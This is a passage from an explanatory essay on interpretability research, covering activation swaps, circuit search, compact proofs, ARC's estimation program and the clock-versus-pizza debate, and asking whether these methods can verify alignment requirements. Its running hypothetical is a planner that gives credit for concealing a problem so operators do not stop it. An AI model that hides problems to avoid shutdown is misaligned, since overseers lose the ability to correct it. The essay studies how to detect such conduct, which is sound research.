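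Many swaps would not reveal the difference. If she lowers *p* only to 0.2, the credit-seeking planner scores the honest plan at 8 and still conceals the problem, so its choice does not change either. In this example *p* must be below 0.1. Raising the predicted probability for every plan alike would test something else, because a system that saves its work when it expects a stop would also respond to that swap, and the algorithmic wording permits this.

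A more serious problem is that the requirement is met when the prediction has no effect on the ranking. If the examiner swaps the wrong part of the network, the ranking also stays the same, and a system that fails the requirement appears to pass. She therefore needs evidence that the swap changed the prediction. For instance, the same swap should change the system's answer when she asks whether a report would lead to a stop. She can conclude that the prediction is there and that the ranking doesn't depend on it along this route only if the answer changes and the ranking doesn't.

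Before running the test, she would need to know or decide the following:

1. whether the network ranks plans at all, since the requirement has no clear meaning for a network that doesn't;
2. which parts hold the predicted request for each plan, and how their activity translates into a probability;
3. whether other parts hold a copy of the prediction that the swap leaves untouched;
4. how to recognize the chosen plan in the output, which is easy for a toy planner and difficult for an agent that writes pages of text and revises them;
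5. which situations supply the bases and sources, including ones in which the system takes the prospect of a stop seriously rather than as a test;
6. what share of matching swaps is enough.

The Sokoban researchers answered the first two questions well, but their network plans only its own moves and has no operators to predict.

A developer could try to put the variable in a known place instead of searching for it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network on interchange interventions so that chosen parts come to play the roles of chosen variables. For the stop requirement, this would answer the second question by design but not the third, because training that rewards the right response at one location does not prevent the network from using the same information elsewhere.

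### What researchers have shown on language models

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combine words like "every", "no" and "not every" in ways that are easy to get wrong. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network built on BERT, a 2018 language model, answered 88% of the hardest test questions correctly, and an older type of network answered 46%. By swapping internal activations between inputs, the researchers found that the BERT network partly followed the procedure used to label the questions, which compares matching phrases and combines the results. They found no such structure in the weaker network.

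Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion weights. The model had to say yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four procedures that would each solve the task perfectly, and searched seven of the model's 32 layers for parts that matched each procedure's variables. At each location they searched, they learned a rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

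| Procedure | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the amount against the lower price first | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Check it against each price separately, then combine | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Compare its distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Treat the range as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

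The first two procedures scored at least as high as the model's own accuracy on the task, which is roughly the most one can expect. The other two scored only a little above their baselines. So Alpaca probably compares the amount with each price and does not compute a midpoint, although a tester who saw only correct answers could not have ruled out the midpoint calculation.

These figures are the highest over all locations and over three runs of the search, which raises the score of every hypothesis somewhat. The stronger evidence is that the map worked on inputs the search had not used. A map learned for the range from $5.49 to $8.49 had an accuracy of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. When the researchers added irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no, the accuracy was 0.83.

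They also ran the search on a randomly initialized network of the same design. It couldn't do the task at all, but the search still found maps with accuracies of up to 0.69, about what one would get by always giving the more common answer. On the new inputs, the maps' accuracy fell to zero. A learned rotation with millions of parameters can evidently produce a match even when the network has no procedure to find, so a developer who reports accuracy only on the inputs used in the search has given little evidence that her network follows the required procedure.

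Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search does not prove that a structure is missing. A variable might have a form that no rotation isolates, and researchers can test only the procedures they think of. This caveat is minor for the claim that certain variables exist in Alpaca, but it matters much more for the stop requirement, because the developer wants to show that the predicted request does not affect the ranking by any route, and most of her evidence would be failed searches.

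Researchers have since used linear maps such as rotations to study how language models do arithmetic, recall facts, judge sentiment, process syntax and track which property belongs to which object. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map to find. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have such variables, so linear methods could miss some in larger models.

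Their review also describes a result by Huang and others that bears on whether knowing a model's procedure helps predict its behavior. The researchers used linear maps to locate variables in a model, then used those variables to predict whether the model would succeed on changed versions of a task. One changed version of the price question gave the amount in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables helped on versions where other ways of predicting success could fail. The model tended to be right when it had fitted the new input to a procedure it already used.

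Each of these variables is a single fact, such as a comparison or a running total, that a model uses to reach a short answer, and the researchers knew in advance which procedures would solve the task. A forecast of how operators will respond to each of several plans is much further removed from the input, and nobody has a list of the procedures a model might use to make it. The method works on a model with 7 billion weights, but it has not yet been tried on the kind of variable an alignment target would mention.

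### The cost of finding the parts

When researchers do not know which circuit does a job, they can search for it by removing parts of the network and checking whether the rest still behaves as the whole did. A network with *n* parts has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible circuits, so trying them all would take about 10<sup>30</sup> checks for just 100 parts. The search therefore has to accept a circuit that may not be the smallest, and how long it takes depends on how far from the smallest that circuit is allowed to be.

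Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, who study the computational complexity of circuit discovery, proposed a modest goal called quasi-minimality. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it performs the task and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. The number of checks needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. If the whole network performs the task and an empty one doesn't, then removing parts one after another must break it at some step. A searcher can test the network at the halfway point of this sequence, then continue in the half that contains the break. For 1,000 parts, this takes about ten checks.

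Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this with stricter goals. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it. Finding such a circuit by repeatedly trying to remove each part takes a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of parts, or on the order of a million for 1,000 parts. A locally minimal circuit may still work after several parts are removed together. A circuit is subset-minimal only if removing any set of parts breaks it. The strictest goal is to find the smallest circuit that works.

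In their toy example, a search that removes one part at a time stops with five parts when one would be enough. The network has six parts, each of which computes a yes-or-no value from the inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and it outputs yes if an odd number of those values are yes. The first part computes *x*<sub>2</sub>, the second and third both compute *x*<sub>1</sub>, the fourth and fifth both compute whether the inputs differ, and the sixth always gives no. The two pairs cancel, so the output is just *x*<sub>2</sub>, which the first part computes on its own. The search can drop only the sixth part, in whatever order it tries them, because removing the first part or one member of a canceling pair changes the output.

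This problem disappears if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, because then if no single part can be removed without breaking the circuit, no set of parts can be either. Hadad and colleagues study when their criteria have this property. They also found a more efficient way to reach the stricter goals, by looking for small sets of parts that block the behavior when removed.

The work depends on both the number of checks and the difficulty of establishing, in each one, that the circuit agrees with the network. Researchers usually compare the two on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network to a copy of the circuit, feed both the same input, and use a verification tool to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance for every input close to the sampled ones. They tested this on the kind of image-recognition networks that verification researchers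 use as benchmarks. Circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input, while the verified circuits still agreed. The proofs depend on the same tools used to verify behavior, which do not scale well to large networks.

Minimal circuits are also poorly suited to checking requirements that forbid something. In the toy example, the second and fourth parts together also compute *x*<sub>2</sub>, without the first. An examiner who found the smallest circuit would know one way the network can get its answer but miss the other. To show that a ranking ignores a prediction, she needs to find every route by which the prediction could affect the ranking.

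### Proofs that use an explanation

Another way to check an explanation of a network's procedure is to see whether it shortens a proof about the network. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. If the explanation is right, a proof that relies on it should not need most of those runs.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained to pick the largest of *K* numbers. With 64 possible numbers and *K* = 4, testing every input would take about 16.8 million runs. If the explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof could instead examine how much more attention the network gives each number than each smaller one. This involves at most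 4,096 pairs, from which the proof could infer a minimum accuracy over all inputs.

The proof remains valid even if the explanation is bad, because it uses the actual weights and assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. A bad explanation only lowers the accuracy that the proof guarantees. The researchers found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs, and that the gap between the guaranteed accuracy and the real one can be used to grade the explanation. By contrast, a high interchange intervention accuracy on sampled swaps guarantees nothing about the swaps that weren't tested.

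The method did not extend far beyond its test case. The networks had one layer and lacked several components of ordinary transformers, and the part of the proof about copying the number to the output remained long. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers, which the paper calls structureless errors. Suppose 100 of these can each shift the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, for a total shift of about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting the output the same way, for a total shift of 1.0. If the right answer leads the next one by 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof fails. In deeper networks these allowances compound.

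A compact proof also differs from what the developer wanted because it establishes that the network is accurate, which is a fact about behavior rather than procedure. It uses the procedure as a means to that result, so a network could satisfy the proof without following the proposed steps exactly, as long as its departures never reduced accuracy too much.

### The Alignment Research Center's program

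The compact-proofs paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume errors are typical. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has built its research program on estimates of this kind. In a personal overview, one of its researchers describes the plan, in which developers would watch a model during training, record each new structure as it forms in the weights, and use these records to improve an estimate of how often the model will cause a catastrophe. They would then train the model to make this estimate small. The plan is meant to work even if no catastrophe ever turns up in a sample, whereas estimating the rate by sampling works only if some do.

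The center calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. The overview's example is whether numbers below 2<sup>30</sup> more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd count, and the quantity to estimate is the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's score is no guide to another's. It therefore uses the 1,000 known scores and treats the rest as zero, which gives 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is wrong, the center expects that there is a reason and that someone could add it to the estimate.

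For a neural network, the estimator works from the weights. Take one neuron that multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This takes one line of arithmetic, while an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by 0.03. In later layers the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method tracks more statistics about their distribution from layer to layer.

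ARC conjectures that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. It calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. The main success so far is such an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with normally distributed inputs. This algorithm reaches a given precision with less computation than sampling.

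Networks with random weights have not learned anything. For trained networks, according to the overview, the researchers don't know how to describe the structure that training creates, and they don't fully understand even one non-trivial example. They have spent little time on inputs like those users send, and less on what the model should be aligned to, which the overview calls the most neglected part of the agenda. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Xu turned to after his work on honest reporters, is mostly on hold because nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

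Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights hid a procedure in this way, no analysis of the finished checkpoint could find it. ARC sees records of training as the way around this problem, so an outside examiner would need those records as well as the weights, however good her tools were.

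In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director divides its program into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon, including the behavior of a trained network, has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could produce explanations as well as networks. He puts the second bet at less than 50%. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He says nobody can currently predict how often a model like GPT-5.6 will solve simple math problems except by running it.

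If the program succeeded, developers could estimate how often a model does harm, but they would still need a function that scores outputs or states of the world to define harm. This is close to davidad's position, in which the mechanism is evidence about a behavioral target. To find out whether a particular model gives credit for avoiding a stop request, a developer would still need the swap test or some other way to connect the words "predicted request" to parts of the network.

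## Whether a network runs one identifiable procedure

The swap test can connect a requirement to parts of a network only if the network runs a procedure that the requirement describes. An algorithmic target depends on the network running such a procedure, and on the description still applying when further training or a different random start changes the circuits. Feature dictionaries for one model differ from run to run, but that could be a fault of the dictionaries. It is harder to determine whether the network itself has one procedure to find.

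The main test case is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. A small network can learn it perfectly, and researchers can run the network on every possible input. Even so, they have disagreed for years about how such networks compute their answers.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of the networks represent each number as a point on a circle, much as a clock face places 3 at 90 degrees and 10 at 300 degrees.

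A network that follows the clock procedure adds the angles. For example, 300 and 90 degrees make 390, the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. Because the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it has to multiply the coordinates to add the angles, using the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can do this multiplication.

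A network that follows the pizza procedure averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The midpoint between 6 and 7 is at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390, the same angle as 30, and so also gives 1. Pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the center, so the totals divide the circle into slices. Ordinary neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values, so the network doesn't need to multiply.

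The pizza procedure gives the right answer a lower score when the midpoint between the two numbers is closer to the center of the circle. On a circle with a radius of 1, the midpoint between 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the center, but the midpoint between 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from it. Numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, have their midpoint exactly at the center, so the network cannot distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close on another.

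Zhong and colleagues compared a network whose attention was fixed at a constant value with one that had ordinary attention. Both answered all 3,481 possible questions correctly, but two other measurements distinguished them. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to a small change in the first number's representation and to a small change in the second's. In the pizza procedure the two responses match, because only the sum of the two representations matters. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the right answer's score depends only on how far apart the two numbers are, and close to 1 if that distance makes no difference.

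| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Measuring gradient symmetricity requires the network's weights, but distance irrelevance depends only on the scores that the network outputs. So whether the clock and the pizza compute the same function depends on whether those scores count as output. If they do, the functions differ, and a behavioral target that mentions scores could distinguish the two networks. If only the final answer counts, the networks compute the same function, and only a target about their internals could distinguish them.

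Many networks fit neither description. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, most circular networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, but some seemed to combine the two. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

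### One template behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

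In their account, each neuron's activity rises and falls in a wave around the circle of numbers. If the circle has 66 numbers and the wave has 11 peaks, the neuron's activity depends only on the remainder after division by 6, and it is active for three of the six remainders. If the circle has 67 numbers, the peaks are about 6.09 apart and no longer line up with whole numbers. The neuron is then active for numbers close to a peak, which the researchers call an approximate coset. A network uses neurons with several different waves, and the right answer is the number that best fits all of them. The number of different waves needed grows only with the logarithm of the circle's size.

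This pattern appeared in transformers and in simpler networks with one to four layers. In the simpler networks, replacing every neuron with a fitted wave did not reduce accuracy. Networks trained on a circle of 66 numbers tended to learn waves that matched exact remainders, as the comparison with the theorem would suggest.

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbors of a starting point before going further. A programmer can store the list of places to visit in different ways without changing the search. McCracken and colleagues think earlier papers disagreed partly because those papers used "algorithm" for the work of one circuit, while they use it for the strategy of the whole network.

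However, while the template rules out a network that memorizes a table of answers, it allows a great many ways of combining waves. The proof that neurons activate on approximate cosets applies to any neuron whose activity is a wave of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that the proof is simple because their definition is so broad, and that most of the work was showing that real neurons produce such waves.

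Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, that networks with constant and with ordinary attention learn the same representations. In their model, a first-layer neuron adds a wave that depends on the first number to a wave that depends on the second. Each wave's phase sets where its peaks fall. If each neuron's two waves have the same phase, two coordinates describe the activity of the whole group of neurons, and they are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, apart from scale. If the phases are unrelated, the description takes four coordinates, and the activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring.

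They examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the clock and the pizza. In both, two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of first-layer neurons. Over more than 700 trained networks, the phases in the two designs were almost indistinguishable. A design that kept the two inputs separate did produce the torus. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They have tested this only for modular addition, and their theorem assumes that neurons have the simple form described above.

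Zhong and colleagues' measurements still show a difference between the published networks, since the right answer's score depends heavily on the distance between the inputs in one and much less in the other. But if the new account is right, the 2023 explanation of that difference was wrong. In about two and a half years, the published account of the same weights went from two procedures to two versions of one template, and then to a single procedure with minor variations. A developer who had required the clock procedure in 2023 could have confirmed it with both measurements, and would have learned in 2025 that her network probably used the pizza's representation.

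It would have been safer for her to choose the level of detail by asking what the requirement was for. If she wanted a network that calculates its answers instead of memorizing them, McCracken and colleagues' template would be enough, and the dispute over the clock would not matter. If she wanted the network to be equally confident whichever pair of numbers produced a total, the template would be too coarse, but she could require that the scores not depend on the distance between the inputs, without naming a procedure. Both choices follow Chandaria and colleagues' idea of a critical level.

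### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

The clock and the pizza at least predict different scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that the usual tests cannot tell apart. They used a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

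The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively. They ran every possible part of it alone and found 85 parts, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activity. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in all, an average of about 536 each.

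Their other search started from procedures, in this case formulas for XOR. They used interchange interventions, the swaps described earlier, to test two of the 56 formulas that a network of this depth could follow. Both formulas had places in the network where every swap gave the predicted result, with 159 such matches in total. So perfect interchange intervention accuracy did not show which of the two formulas the network followed.

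The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for whole procedures rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. If anything, these counts are too low, because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits.

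The paper also examines a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each did those layers' part of the task perfectly, so the problem is not limited to networks with two inputs.

These numbers exaggerate the difficulty for an algorithmic target. The study counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different neurons, but an algorithmic target does not specify which neurons run the procedure. A circuit that can compute XOR alone may also be one that the full network hardly uses. XOR is an unusually weak test too, because apart from some random noise the network has only four possible inputs, and therefore 16 pairs of base and source. The modular addition networks have about 12 million such pairs, so a wrong procedure is much less likely to match by chance.

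Another result suggests that a network's procedure is easier to identify when the network does more tasks. When the researchers trained one network to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they added operations, up to four. Large language models do a huge number of tasks with the same weights, so they may allow fewer rival explanations. But in the experiment the number stopped falling well above one, and nobody has shown what happens at a larger scale.

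### When the map can be anything

Geiger and colleagues recount that early philosophers of computation thought a physical system carried out a computation if someone could map its states to the states of the computation in the right order. Critics argued that this condition was trivial because almost any system would meet it under some map. David Chalmers responded that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the computation's parts. Interchange interventions test for these causal relations.

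Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, gave the proof mentioned earlier, that even this test is trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Their proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. Some pattern of activity in each layer leads to each possible output.
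4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, for the procedure's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers.

These assumptions are enough because, if activity in a layer identifies the input exactly, a complicated map can recover the input, calculate whatever variable the procedure needs, and translate the result of a swap into activity that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the examiner attributes to the network.

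Sutter and colleagues tested how easily a network can be matched to a proposed procedure. On the task of matching two pairs, for which earlier researchers had needed a rotation, they compared maps that assigned variables to individual neurons, linear maps such as rotations, and more powerful maps that were themselves small neural networks. With linear maps, the accuracy for two plausible procedures fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer kept their variables in an accessible form there. With the neural network maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

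They repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. The procedure checks whether the names come in the same order the second time and chooses the recipient accordingly. Only the larger models learned the task, but the powerful map matched the procedure perfectly to untrained, randomly initialized models of every size.

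Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples held out from the search, and this did not expose the problem. Wu and colleagues' maps for untrained networks did fail on new inputs, but those maps were rotations, and the inputs came from a different price range. A developer who wants to use generalization as a check should therefore test on inputs that differ in kind from those used in the search, not just on held-out examples.

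Every map, including the powerful one, stayed at about 50% for a procedure that begins by copying the first item into a variable. Sutter and colleagues think their powerful map was too small for this procedure, since the network's activity seems to contain the item's identity.

The theorem matters most for the cases that motivate an algorithmic target, such as the two planners that always make the same choices although one gives slight credit for avoiding a stop request. If any map is allowed, each planner counts as running both procedures, so the algorithmic requirement does not distinguish them. The theorem does not cover two systems that give different outputs on some input, but a behavioral target can already distinguish those. Without a limit on the map, an algorithmic target therefore adds nothing to a behavioral one.

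### Limits on the map and more demanding tests

One reply is to limit how complicated the map may be, since the proof no longer works if only linear maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues object that this rule assumes networks store information linearly. A developer who follows the rule may miss a real variable, but without any limit on the map, the developer will find variables even where there are none. Researchers who used probes argued about a similar trade-off for years without settling it.

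The Pythia experiments suggest a partial solution. In the largest model, a powerful map matched the procedure at every stage of training. Simpler maps matched it only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The powerful map's accuracy therefore revealed nothing about what the model had learned, but the simplicity of the map needed to match the procedure did. A developer could report the accuracy of increasingly complicated maps on both the trained network and an untrained one. If a procedure fits the trained network under a simple map but fits the untrained one only under a complicated map, there is some reason to think the trained network runs that procedure.

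This comparison works better for checking that a link is present than for checking that one is absent. A developer who finds a required link under a simple map has good evidence that the network meets the requirement. But the claim that a planner ignores the predicted stop request would still rest on failing to find a link. More complicated maps would not help much, because they can also find links that the network does not use.

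Another reply is to demand more interventions. Interchange interventions use only values that some real input would produce, and Sutter and colleagues proved their theorem for these interventions. A stricter test would also set variables to combinations that no input produces, which would exclude some false explanations. But it would put the network into states it never reaches in use, and its behavior there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, and requiring evidence from interventions that the parts it leaves out have no effect. This would count against a circuit that works alone but leaves out parts that the full network relies on.

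Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe a planet's motion in terms of forces, or with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which refer to different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They can use any of these formulations without deciding which is true. Explanations of a network may be similar, in which case they could be useful as long as they predict its behavior and help people control it. Geiger and colleagues likewise think the best way to study which maps to allow is through generalization and prediction.

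That is a good answer for a scientist, but a developer also needs to know whether the network meets a requirement, and two explanations that predict the same behavior can disagree about that. Suppose a requirement on the XOR network said that nothing in it may compute whether both inputs are true. The network would fail if explained as "at least one, but not both" and pass if explained as "one without the other." Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably settle the disagreement. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, more than one explanation remained even after choosing the sparsest circuit.

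### Comparing networks without naming the procedure

If many descriptions fit equally well, a developer could ask whether two networks run equivalent procedures without determining which procedure they run. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use "interpretation" to mean a procedure described at a chosen level of detail, because they found that defining equivalence without a level has absurd consequences. The clock and the pizza are equivalent at the level of McCracken and colleagues' template but not at a finer level.

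Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva approximate the definition with a test they call Congruity. They make variants of each of two networks by changing parts outside the circuit that does the task, which should leave the procedure unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activity into another's. If the two networks run equivalent procedures, a variant of the first network should be as similar to the second network as it is to the original.

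In each round, the test checks for both networks whether a variant is at least as close to its own original as to the other network. A test with 100 rounds makes 200 comparisons. If this holds in 100 of them, as expected by chance, the Congruity score is 1. If it holds in 190, the score is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on the task of deciding whether ten numbers include each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and built 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high against each other. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The scores thus reflected how much the procedures differed as well as whether they did.

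Sun and Toneva then applied the test to existing language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, which had to complete a sentence with the right recipient's name. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. On this task, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights matched one with 160 million, which suggests that researchers could study the small model and apply the result to the large one. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

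A developer could use a test like this after further training. If someone has carefully established that one checkpoint meets the requirement, a high score for the next checkpoint would be evidence that the network still runs the same procedure. The developer would still need the full analysis for the first checkpoint, but would not have to repeat it for each later one.

The test also has some of the problems it was meant to avoid. Making variants requires knowing which parts belong to the circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network, and a part that is irrelevant to one may be essential to another. Linear comparison of activity can miss differences that the network stores in other ways. The scores for language models come from 200 sentences of one kind, so the test would probably miss a procedure that differs only in rare situations. It is also unclear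 what score would show that two procedures are the same. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's prediction of ordinary text with its identification of parts of speech, the score was 0.48, which alone is little evidence either way.

### A target over a class of procedures

An algorithmic target can cover a class of procedures, as some of the targets discussed earlier do. For example, any procedure with the right dependencies meets the requirement on the diamond reporter, so the developer doesn't need to know which one the reporter uses.

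An alignment target that specifies a procedure for the network to run has a definite meaning only if the developer also states which maps from the network to the procedure's variables she will accept and which interventions the test must include. For example, "The answer depends on the predictor's representation of the diamond" rules out almost nothing if any map can count as finding that representation. If the test allows only linear maps and uses a fixed set of activation swaps, an examiner could disprove the claim. Two developers who choose different limits have stated different targets, even if they use the same words.

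It does no harm for several explanations of a network to pass the tests, as long as the requirement is met under all of them or under none. In every such explanation of the XOR network, the output depends on both inputs, so a requirement about that dependence would have a clear answer. Only some of the explanations include a part that computes "both", so a requirement about such a part would not have one. A developer cannot list every explanation of a language model to check this, but she can test each required dependency directly, as in the diamond example, without a complete account of the network.

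For large models, the dispute depends on whether rival explanations survive serious attempts to tell them apart. Two teams could independently analyze the same model, with the same limits on how they map a procedure onto the network, and propose different procedures for a behavior that matters for safety. They would then look for an activation swap on which the two procedures predict different results, run it, and repeat. If one procedure kept predicting the results better, or if the two differed only in ways that don't affect the requirement, an algorithmic target would have something definite to refer to. If both fit the results of every swap the teams could think of but still implied opposite answers about whether the model meets the requirement, the target would have nothing definite to refer to, at least at that level of detail.

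The teams would also have to check whether the winning procedure fits a new checkpoint under equally simple maps, and whether it fits an untrained network much worse. The existing evidence comes from networks that add, compare or complete sentences with a name, tasks for which researchers could write down the candidate procedures beforehand. For a model's plans or its honesty, someone would first have to propose a procedure precise enough to compare with alternatives.
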